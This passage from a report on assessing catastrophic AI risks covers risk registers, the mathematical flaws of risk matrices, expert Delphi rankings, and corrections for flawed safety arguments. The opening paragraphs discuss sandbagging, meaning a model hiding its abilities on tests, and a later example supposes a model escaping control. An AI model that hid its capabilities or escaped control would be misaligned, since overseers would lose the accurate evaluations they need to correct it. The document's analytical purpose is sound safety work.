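In the earlier network, a model that would help attackers failed the test only 10% of the time, so a failure lowered the probability of serious help from 10% to 1.4%. If such a model might hide its ability, and would therefore fail half the time, a failure is much weaker evidence of safety and lowers the probability only to 6.5%.

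Sandbagging is also a shared cause of error. If a model hides its abilities, the estimates for every scenario that uses its scores will be too low, so adding more scenarios won't help. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would influence their results more than any other factor, but they left it out of their first models. A developer worried about loss of control can't leave it out, because a system that hides its abilities is one of the main things it fears. The developer needs separate evidence about whether the model recognises tests, and should lower its confidence in all the scores if the model does.

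### Checking a forecast of something that hasn't happened

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and waiting for one wouldn't help much. Suppose one model puts the annual chance of a deadly man-made epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, the two medians from the biology study. Ten years without such an epidemic would favour the lower figure by odds of only 1.13 to 1. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take about 190 years without one, and by then the technology would have changed too much for either figure to apply.

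Parts of a model are easier to check. SaferAI's researchers hope to publish predictions before an uplift study begins and compare them with its results. One of their ransomware models also predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, the number of certain attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If that doesn't happen, some of the estimates are probably wrong. Even if it does, the cause will be hard to establish, because AI models and criminals' habits both keep changing. A model that predicts common attacks well can also still be wrong about rare, catastrophic ones.

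A developer can also have a second team model the same risk with different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement about what to do may matter more than agreement about the total harm. Two teams might estimate the annual damage at $100 million and $1 billion, but both find that screening DNA orders would prevent more harm than better filters on the AI. That agreement is a good enough reason to start with screening, unless both teams have overlooked the same thing.

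## Scoring risks in a register and a matrix

By this stage, a developer may have dozens of scenarios, each with its own diagrams, expert estimates and test results, spread across the files of several teams. A risk register collects them in one list that somebody keeps up to date. A risk matrix then sorts the entries by likelihood and severity so managers can decide which to deal with first. Both tools are simple, but a matrix can rank risks in badly the wrong order even when the estimates are sound.

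### What a register entry contains

Koessler and Schuett describe registers as a traditional way to record assessments, but they think more research is needed on how AI developers should document and report their results. At a minimum, someone who missed the discussions should be able to check an entry and act on it. The invented entry below covers one misuse risk.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Within a year, a group of fewer than ten people uses the model to make and release a virus that kills at least 1 million people |
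| Causes | The model explains why laboratory steps failed; disguised requests get past the filters; some DNA suppliers don't screen orders |
| Likelihood before safeguards | Band 3 (0.1% to 1% a year). Best estimate 0.3%, range 0.02% to 2% |
| Severity | Band 4 (1 million to 100 million deaths). Best estimate 5 million, range 1 million to 2 billion |
| Confidence | Low, because only two of the seven experts saw the test results |
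| Safeguards | Filters on biology questions, identity checks for laboratory users, monitoring of accounts |
| Residual risk | Likelihood band 2 (0.01% to 0.1% a year). Best estimate 0.06%, range 0.005% to 1%. Severity unchanged |
| Owner | The head of biosecurity, who can restrict access to the model |
| Review | When the model gains a laboratory tool, when anyone reports a way round the filters, or after three months |

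The scenario specifies an actor, an action, a result and a period, as a good question for an expert panel does. The two likelihoods imply that the safeguards prevent four out of five attacks that would otherwise succeed. Before recording them, the team has to check that the experts who gave 0.3% were imagining a model without filters. If the experts had already allowed for the filters, the entry counts them twice.

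A register should record confidence in its own field because it is easy to confuse a low probability with a poorly supported one. An estimate of 0.06% could be based on years of incident logs or on guesswork. Here the top of the range is about 17 times the best estimate, so a manager shouldn't treat the risk as settled.

Each risk's owner should be someone with the power to act on it. If the owner is an analyst who can't restrict the model, the entry can stay accurate for a year while nobody reduces the risk. The review triggers should be events that somebody will notice. "When the risk changes significantly" doesn't work as a trigger, because the team would have to do the review to find out whether the risk had changed.

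### Building the matrix

To build a matrix, a team defines one scale for likelihood and another for severity, usually with three to five bands each, and states the period that the likelihoods cover. It then gives each combination of bands a priority. It may also set rules, such as requiring the company to treat any risk in the top band of both scales. The invented entry uses these bands.

| Band | Likelihood in a year | Deaths |
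|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.01% | Fewer than 100 |
| 2 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 to 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.1% to 1% | 10,000 to 1 million |
| 4 | 1% to 10% | 1 million to 100 million |
| 5 | Above 10% | More than 100 million |

The limits rise tenfold or a hundredfold at each step because the risks differ by that much. Five equal likelihood bands would each cover 20 percentage points, so a 15% chance of catastrophe would share the lowest band with a one-in-a-million chance. If five equal severity bands covered the world population of about 8 billion, each would span 1.6 billion deaths, and a virus that killed 5 million people would count as minor.

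The UK government's National Risk Register also uses widening bands. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes a likelihood scale with five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, with each boundary five times the last. Touzet and colleagues class the register as semi-quantitative, meaning that it attaches numbers to otherwise qualitative judgements. The scale works for floods, but many extinction scenarios would fall into its lowest band, whether their probability was one in a thousand or one in a million.

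Teams often multiply the two band numbers to get a score. The virus in the register scores 3 × 4 = 12 before safeguards and 2 × 4 = 8 after. The score falls by a third, although the safeguards cut the likelihood by 80%.

The arithmetic goes wrong because band numbers are ordinal. They show an order, like places in a race, and don't show how far apart the bands are. Moving from severity band 3 to band 4 raises the number by a third and the deaths by a factor of about 100. When bands widen by a constant factor, their numbers behave like logarithms, and multiplying two quantities means adding their logarithms:

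$$\log_{10}(p \times x) = \log_{10} p + \log_{10} x$$

Here $p$ is the probability and $x$ the number of deaths. A team that wants a single number from these bands should therefore add the band numbers, counting severity twice because each severity band is a hundredfold step and each likelihood band a tenfold one. Multiplying them instead gives a score of 8 both to a risk in likelihood band 4 and severity band 2 and to a risk in likelihood band 2 and severity band 4. Yet at the middle of the bands on a logarithmic scale, the first risk has about 32 expected deaths a year and the second about 3,200. Multiplied scores tend to make rare catastrophes look less important than they are, which is a serious flaw when assessing existential risks.

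### A rank reversal

Suppose the register contains an engineered virus and a cyberattack on food distribution that causes a famine.

| | Virus | Famine |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood in a year | 0.9% (band 3) | 1.1% (band 4) |
| Deaths | 90 million (band 4) | 1.1 million (band 4) |
| Score | 12 | 16 |
| Expected deaths in a year | 810,000 | 12,100 |

The famine ranks first by score, although the virus has about 67 times as many expected deaths. This happens because the two likelihoods are nearly the same but fall in adjacent bands, while the deaths differ about eightyfold but fall in the same band. A manager who sees only the scores can't detect the mistake.

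The top severity band has no upper limit, so it includes both a disaster that kills 150 million people and human extinction. If each has a likelihood of 0.5% a year, both score 15, but the expected deaths per year are 750,000 for the disaster and about 40 million for extinction. A safeguard that reduced extinction to a disaster that killed 2% of humanity would leave the score unchanged. Koessler and Schuett propose adding a "global" band to a 2023 matrix by Khlaaf, whose "catastrophic" band starts at a single death. This is an improvement, but the new band would still include both 150 million deaths and extinction.

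Scores also depend on how finely the team divides its risks. A disaster with a likelihood of 2% and a severity in band 4 scores 16. If the team splits it into ten routes with a likelihood of 0.2% each, every route scores 12, although the total risk is unchanged. Many risks with modest scores can also add up to a large total risk. Twenty independent risks with a likelihood of 0.9% each are all in likelihood band 3, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 17%, which is in band 5. Koessler and Schuett advise describing all risks at the same level of detail. This makes the entries easier to compare but doesn't help the team add them up.

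### Cox's conditions

The risk analyst Tony Cox made the best-known criticism of matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is that each cell covers a wide range. In the matrix above, the cell where both bands are 4 runs from 10,000 to 10 million expected deaths a year. Anyone who has only the matrix has to guess which of two risks in that cell is larger.

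Cox also worked out what a matrix must look like if its colours are to agree with risk measured as probability times severity. He put both on scales from 0 to 1 and used green for the lowest priority and red for the highest. As Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains, he set three conditions:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
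- **Betweenness:** a risk that grows in both probability and severity can't go from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of equal size get the same colour, at least where that colour is red or green.

Even these modest requirements rule out most designs. Risks of equal size $n$ lie on the curve $p = n/x$, which slopes downward because a more severe event must be less likely to carry the same risk. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge would cross it at an angle, because the edge is vertical or horizontal. Part of the green cell would then lie above the curve and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones, which violates weak consistency. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge, and the matrix needs at least three colours.

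Red cells also cannot appear in the bottom row or the left-hand column. The bottom row includes probabilities down to zero, so every cell in it contains some risks smaller than some in the green corner. The same applies to the left-hand column, which includes severities down to zero. For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three colours, only one colour pattern meets all the conditions.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
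|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium probability** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low probability** | Green | Green | Green |

Many organisations don't follow these rules. According to an article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, most of the papers in a review of oil-industry risk matrices had matrices with inconsistently coloured cells, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

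The bottom right-hand cell is a problem for existential risk because a consistent matrix gives low-probability extinction the same colour as a low-probability minor harm. This happens when the lowest likelihood band extends down to zero. If a developer instead sets the bottom of that band at 0.001% and lists less likely risks separately, an event in the band with more than 100 million deaths has at least 1,000 expected deaths a year. A risk in the bottom left-hand cell has at most 0.01, so the developer can colour the bottom right-hand cell red without breaking weak consistency. Red and green cells still can't share an edge, because the curves of equal risk also slope downward on a logarithmic scale.

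### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most serious result concerns risks whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse events tend to be rarer. Suppose a two-by-two matrix, divided at 0.5 on each scale, rates a risk as high if both values are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose also that the frequency and severity of every risk in the register add up to 0.75.

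| Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore always be wrong, whereas tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time.

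The example is artificial, but negative correlation between frequency and severity is common. Organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents, which makes those accidents rarer. Risks from AI follow the same pattern, since chatbot-assisted fraud happens often and the loss of human control has never happened.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions in Canada, ranging from common and mild viruses to HIV. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. Their matrix used logarithmic bands and put the infections in a sensible order, with every medium risk larger than every low one. But the low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They produced a rank reversal only by adding data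 points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones.

This suggests that logarithmic bands prevent the worst problems Cox described, at least sometimes. It isn't strong evidence, because few of the infections rated above low, so there were few pairs the matrix could get wrong. Vatanpour and colleagues also chose the severity values themselves, in powers of ten. They conclude that organisations can keep using matrices to inform decisions but shouldn't base decisions on a matrix alone.

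### What people think "unlikely" means

Some matrices have only words such as "rare" or "unlikely" for their likelihood bands, and readers disagree widely about what these mean. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to use such words consistently but that people differ from one another, so one person may use "likely" for anything above 50% and another for anything above 75%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. If a developer used "rare" for its band from 0.01% to 0.1%, a reader who took the word to mean 10% would overestimate the risk at least a hundredfold.

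Official scales that tie words to numbers don't help much with low probabilities. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that they typically have five to nine steps and are symmetrical, so they have as many terms for near-certainties as for remote possibilities. The lowest term used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%, which would include most of the probabilities that developers disagree about.

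Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether printing the numbers helps. They showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports containing terms such as "very unlikely", and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers meant. They measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, an answer of 1% to 15% and an official range of 5% to 20% share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

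The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range appeared in brackets beside them. Putting the ranges in a linked table, or in a box shown under the mouse pointer, made no substantial difference. An earlier study by Budescu and colleagues, which Wintle and colleagues extended, suggests why. Its participants read sentences from IPCC reports, and those who had a link to a table of definitions opened it only one time in eight.

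Printed probability ranges help a good deal if they are right next to the word they define, though many people still misinterpret the word. The order of the word and the number may matter too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". People tended to think of outcomes at the extreme end of the range or beyond it when the word came first, but their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one when the number came first.

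Wintle and colleagues also note that people interpret an ambiguous term differently depending on how severe the outcome is. This is a particular problem for a matrix, which is supposed to keep likelihood and severity separate. If "unlikely" suggests one probability for a data leak and another for a pandemic, the likelihood band already partly reflects severity. A developer can avoid most of this problem by printing a numerical range such as "0.01% to 0.1% a year" on the axis, with or without a word after it.

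### The case for matrices

Matrices are still used despite this criticism because they are useful in meetings. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) argues that they keep a workshop on track, direct attention to the highest priorities and present complicated information concisely. He adds that the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. According to Koessler and Schuett, a matrix also lets an AI developer compare catastrophic risks with its financial and legal risks.

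But a matrix doesn't necessarily make risks easier to understand. Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. In the first, people used either a matrix or a short text to compare hypothetical flood risks, for example to judge which of two risks had fallen the most. On average, people with a standard matrix got 7.6 of the 18 comparisons right and those with the text got 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly better than those with the text.

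The second experiment changed the labels on the axes. Each band stood for a value five times greater than the one before, and all the participants had been told so. Some saw the bands labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the first set of labels and 10.4 with the second. Part of the gain came from questions that people could answer by reading the new labels, but most of it remained without those questions. Across these comparisons and some easier questions combined, people did better with either kind of matrix than with the text.

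Colour can also distort decisions. In *Which risk should I fix?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, even when another choice would have reduced the danger more. The bias was strongest in people who were good with numbers, who are also the most likely to use a matrix at work. A safety team that wants its chart to look better could spend its budget on a risk just above the yellow line and leave a much larger one deep in the red.

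Talbot objects that studying a poorly defined matrix separately from the information that goes into it doesn't reflect real use. This is a fair criticism of these experiments, since most participants weren't risk managers and they had no colleagues to consult. But it doesn't address the mathematical problem, because the virus and the famine would still swap places if the company ranked them by score, even after the best discussion.

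Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping accident scenarios and checking the most important safeguards. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. Until someone tests this rigorously, it is reasonable to use a matrix as a meeting agenda, provided that the company ranks its risks another way.

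### Repairs

The most important fix is to keep the original estimates. If the register lists 0.9% and 90 million deaths alongside bands 3 and 4, anyone can sort the entries by expected deaths and see that the virus comes first. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a related method from drinking-water safety in Alberta, where planners give each band a numerical value and multiply the values to decide where each risk goes. This probably avoids the worst reversals, but the result depends on how good the values are.

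A team can also replace the grid with a chart that has logarithmic axes, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance and risks with equal expected deaths lie on a straight diagonal line. The virus and the famine would lie on lines nearly two tenfold steps apart, making them easy to tell apart. Each risk should appear as a box covering its range of likelihoods and deaths. After safeguards, the virus from the register entry has a likelihood of 0.005% to 1% and a death toll of 1 million to 2 billion. Its box would cover six cells of the original matrix, with scores from 4 to 15, so the single score of 8 makes the team's estimate look more precise than it is.

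Even experts can misread logarithmic axes. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic. The chart should therefore show actual values, such as "1 million deaths", and the presenter should explain the steps on the axes every time.

Extinction needs a separate band at the top, with its own rule, such as requiring board review at any likelihood above a stated minimum. It also needs its own entries in the register. If some experts think the virus could kill everyone, the team should ask how likely that is and record the answer separately. Extending the range from 2 billion deaths to 8 billion would obscure the most important possibility. How much worse extinction is than 150 million deaths is partly a moral question, which the choice of bands can't settle.

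Finally, nobody should multiply ordinal scores, and some high-risk industries apparently manage without doing so. Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, wrote in a comment on Eight to Late's article that his programme defines the five levels on each axis in specific engineering terms. A risk board uses the matrix to decide what work will reduce each risk, and that work goes into the project's master schedule. An AI developer could come closest to this by defining a band by something it can observe, such as how many of its safeguards an outside team has defeated.

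When a team cannot defend even a rough estimate of likelihood, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing the likelihood axis with vulnerability. The team rates vulnerability to each risk as high, medium or low, based on factors such as how well the safeguards work and how quickly the harm would develop. These factors are easier to judge than the probability of an unprecedented event. But two risks can get the same vulnerability rating even if thousands of criminals are attempting one and nobody is attempting the other, so the team should still record what it knows about the number of attempts.

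## Comparing risks that differ in kind

Suppose a developer has fixed the problems with its matrix and has good estimates for three risks over the next ten years. The first is a pandemic that an attacker starts with help from AI. The second is a loss of control that ends in human extinction. In the third, a small group uses AI to take power over 4 billion people, and nobody can remove the group. The numbers below are invented.

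| Risk | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1% | 100 million | 1 million |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |
| Concentration of power | 2% | 1 million | 20,000 |

Concentration of power ranks first by likelihood and last by expected deaths. Neither ranking counts its main harm, the loss of freedom for 4 billion people. To compare that harm with deaths, the developer has to decide what percentage of a death to count for each person living under such a regime. At 1%, this risk stays last. At 5% it overtakes the pandemic, and above about 10% it comes first. Research on AI cannot determine which percentage is right.

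Jackson and colleagues observe that researchers have few systematic methods for comparing the importance of catastrophic AI scenarios, which makes it hard to use the scenarios to decide which safeguards should come first.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository on one scale. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. Between rounds, the experts saw other people's anonymous reasons and charts of the group's answers. Each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated the severity of each risk.

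For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity that the harm could reach over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The rubric defined each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

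| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
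| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030. These are the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, with 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
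|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

Even with mitigations, experts still put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for all 24 risks, and above 10% for five of them: the three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of what experts believe rather than calibrated frequencies.

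### Why the top five are almost tied

The mean scores of the top five risks differ by at most 0.05, which is how much a mean would rise if a panel moved 5 of its 100 points up one level. The means were 0.36 to 0.53 lower in the scenario with mitigations, so the difference between the two scenarios is much clearer than the differences among the top five risks.

The order also depends on the measure. Competitive dynamics shares first place on mean severity but comes fourth of the five on the chance of catastrophe (level 5). The two measures can differ because the mean treats the gaps between levels as equal, as multiplied matrix scores do. For example, a risk with 50 points on level 3 and 50 on level 4 has a mean of 3.5 and no chance of catastrophe. A risk with 10 points on level 2, 50 on level 3, and 20 each on levels 4 and 5 has the same mean but a 20% chance of catastrophe.

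The five intervals for the chance of catastrophe all overlap, but some comparisons are still fairly secure. If the errors are independent, the intervals imply about a 55% chance that a much larger panel of similar experts would rank dangerous capabilities above weapons and cyberattacks, and an over 99% chance that it would rank dangerous capabilities above false information. The errors are only roughly independent, because many people rated several risks. The intervals account for chance differences in which experts took part, but not for a mistake that most of them share.

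The same experts also ranked the risks differently when asked a different question. Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to choose from the full list up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question and 20th on severity. Only people with relevant expertise rated a risk's severity, and they may know more about the risk but may also be unusually worried about it.

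### Very different losses at the same level

The rubric's catastrophic level begins at either 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which equates each death with a loss of $100,000. If a developer values preventing one death at $10 million, which is in the range that US regulators use, 1 million deaths are as bad as losing $10 trillion. At that value, the financial threshold is a hundred times too low. The severe level includes both an authoritarian takeover and a loss of $100 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the entries at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

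The experts' percentages can therefore refer to different kinds of harm. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, enough to reach $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the result would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing society. An expert thinking of such losses and one thinking of an engineered virus might both give a high chance of catastrophe. A developer can't tell from the average estimate how much of the risk is of mass death, let alone extinction.

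After testing the survey on six experts, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already exceeded it. The change left no level for a loss of $50 billion. The rubric also had no column for harm to AI systems, so the researchers left the AI welfare results out of their charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings to mean that AI welfare is unimportant.

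### Causes ranked beside their effects

Competitive dynamics means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems too early. The race causes most of its harm through other risks on the list, such as cyberattacks or misaligned AI. One expert raised their rating of competitive dynamics for this reason, writing that severe harms "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". Another expert, when rating lack of transparency, refused to count harm that they thought belonged under the risks that follow from it. Both approaches are reasonable, but a ranking that mixes them compares the full consequences of one risk with only the direct harm from another.

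Some categories also cover the same event. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, so both categories rank high partly because of the same danger. The 18 chances therefore should not be combined as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the true figure, which the study did not estimate, could be far lower if many of the risks cover the same event.

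A developer can avoid this problem by ranking outcomes, such as a pandemic or permanent loss of control, separately from causes, such as racing or weak regulation. The developer would rank each cause by how much harm it adds across all the outcomes.

### Why the tournaments gave far lower figures

The forecasting tournaments described earlier produced far lower probabilities, which Saeri and colleagues put at between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. But the main tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people, 800 times as many as the Delphi study required. It also had no alternative threshold for financial losses or lost freedom.

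The two sets of numbers could therefore both be right. If the chance of exceeding a given death toll is inversely proportional to the square root of that toll, a 10% chance of more than 1 million deaths implies about a 0.35% chance of more than 800 million. Part of the gap may still reflect who took part, since the Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists, many of whom had volunteered.

Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are within a factor of ten of forecasts on public platforms. The forecasting question they cite is about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so the comparison doesn't test the experts' figures for events that kill more than a million people.

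### How much worse is extinction?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history, which could otherwise continue for a very long time.

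How much a developer agrees with Parfit depends on whether it counts people who haven't been born. The table assumes that the world population is 8 billion, that 100 million people are born each year if humanity survives, and that survivors rebuild after the smaller war. It leaves out births lost during the recovery.

| View | Extinction compared with the death of 99% of people |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 1.01 times as bad |
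| Future people count, but 1% less for each year until their birth | About 2.3 times as bad |
| Future people count equally, and humanity would have lasted another million years | About 12,600 times as bad |

Each view has serious defenders. Those who hold the first can argue that people who never exist lose nothing, and those who hold the last can reply that when a person is born doesn't affect how much their life matters. The middle view needs a discount rate, and people don't agree on how to choose one for human lives.

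Another approach is to ask whether humanity could recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses this test to separate existential harm from catastrophic harm, which it describes as harm to roughly 10% of the world's population. By this test, a regime that nobody can ever remove might be existential even if it kills few people, while a pandemic that kills billions might not be. The developer then has to judge whether the regime would last, which is at least partly a factual question.

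Some comparisons don't depend on the moral view. In the opening example, loss of control has eight times as many expected deaths as the pandemic even if only living people count, and giving weight to future generations widens the gap. A developer should look for such cases first. Where the moral view does change which risk ranks higher, the developer should report the result under each view rather than let an analyst choose one.

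### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, any extinction scenario with a probability above one in 100 million has a higher expected loss than the pandemic. Nobody can tell whether an event of this kind has a probability of one in 100 million or one in 10 billion, so the ranking would depend on the least reliable numbers in the register.

One expert in the Delphi study thought it more than 99.999% likely that AI welfare was no risk at all, but added that AI systems capable of suffering might suffer far more than all factory-farmed animals ever have. Multiplying such a small probability by so much suffering could still rank AI welfare first, above risks that the expert considered far more likely.

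People who multiply probabilities by stakes argue that it is reckless to treat a small probability as zero. If someone is 99% sure that the future holds one unit of value and gives a 1% chance to a future with a million units, the second possibility contributes almost all of the expected value. Critics reply that the 1% is often only a polite way to express doubt, and that if people give at least 1% to every idea they can describe, whoever describes the largest stakes will always win the argument. These critics think the probability should usually fall as the claimed stakes rise, unless evidence supports the claim.

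The stakes may also be smaller, because preventing extinction this decade secures a million-year future only if the later risk of extinction is very small. If that risk is 10% in every later century, humanity can expect to last about ten more centuries. At 100 million births a year, that means about 100 billion future lives, a thousandth of the earlier figure.

A 0.1% or 1% probability of extinction is too high to ignore, since the risk ranks high even without counting future generations. For much smaller probabilities, a developer can require a specific scenario and some evidence before multiplying the probability by the harm. It should also show how much of the total expected harm comes from scenarios with a probability below, say, one in a million. If most of it does, the total depends mainly on a few numbers that nobody can check.

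### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have another weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report can give the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Call the report's figure $p$, the chance that its argument is flawed $f$, and the chance of the catastrophe in that case $q$. The probability that matters for a decision is

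$$P = (1-f)\,p + f\,q$$

Suppose a safety team argues that the chance of its model escaping control is one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of escape is 1%. Then

$$P = 0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0001$$

Once the team allows for the possibility of a mistake, the risk of the model escaping is about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times the team's original figure. Almost all of the risk comes from that possibility. Allowing for mistakes can therefore change how risks rank. Under the original figure, a well-studied danger with a probability of one in 50,000 looks 20 times more likely than the escape. After the correction, the escape is about five times more likely than that danger.

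A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, but about 1% to 2% of the drug doses they give are wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

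To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In the escape example, the theory might be that an AI system can't escape without long-term planning. The model might be that a set of tests measures its ability to plan that way. The calculations turn the test scores into a probability. If the theory is 98% likely to be adequate, the model 95% likely given the theory, and the calculations 99% likely to be correct, the whole argument has a 92% chance of being sound. If the chance of escape is 1% when the argument is unsound, the overall chance of escape is about one in 1,300.

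The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument fails, because the team then has to fall back on what it believed beforehand. Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risks can range from 0.1% to 30%. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, the total risk would range from about one in 90,000 to one in 330. The formula is therefore more useful for warning against very low estimates than for replacing them with precise ones.

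Errors could also make the true risk lower than the estimate, as Ord and colleagues accept in general, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The correction hardly matters for larger estimates. With the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if there is one, an estimate of 10% would become 9.9%.

A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the risk if its possible flaws are unrelated to those of the first. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the risk drops to about two in a million. Two arguments that rely on the same tests don't give this benefit.

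*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. It suggests there might be a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the collider's safety assessment was flawed. That figure is only an upper limit on the extra risk, because an experiment is usually safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed.

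### Familiar dangers and speculative ones

Two risks can have the same best estimate and still need different treatment. Suppose a drug causes liver damage in 100 of 10,000 trial patients. The estimated risk is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. Suppose also that a panel's median estimate for a catastrophe involving AI is 1%, but its estimates range from 0.1% to 10%.

Carpenter and colleagues explain why the first number is so much firmer. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, so the main remaining question is how often a given dose causes it. Researchers needed more than a century to develop the shared terms, tests and reporting systems that let them count such cases. For a biological weapon designed with AI, analysts don't yet know what the weapon would be or how anyone would use it. Carpenter and colleagues cite a RAND exercise in which teams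 playing attackers gained little from a language model. They ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon, which the exercise could not settle.

If the wider range of the AI estimate is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its mean is about 2%, so the expected harm is twice what the median suggests. Further research is also more useful for the AI risk. Another drug trial would barely change the 1% estimate for the drug, whereas a good test of the AI model could show that the developer should act at once or turn to something else. Research on a risk can therefore be worth funding before expensive safeguards are justified.

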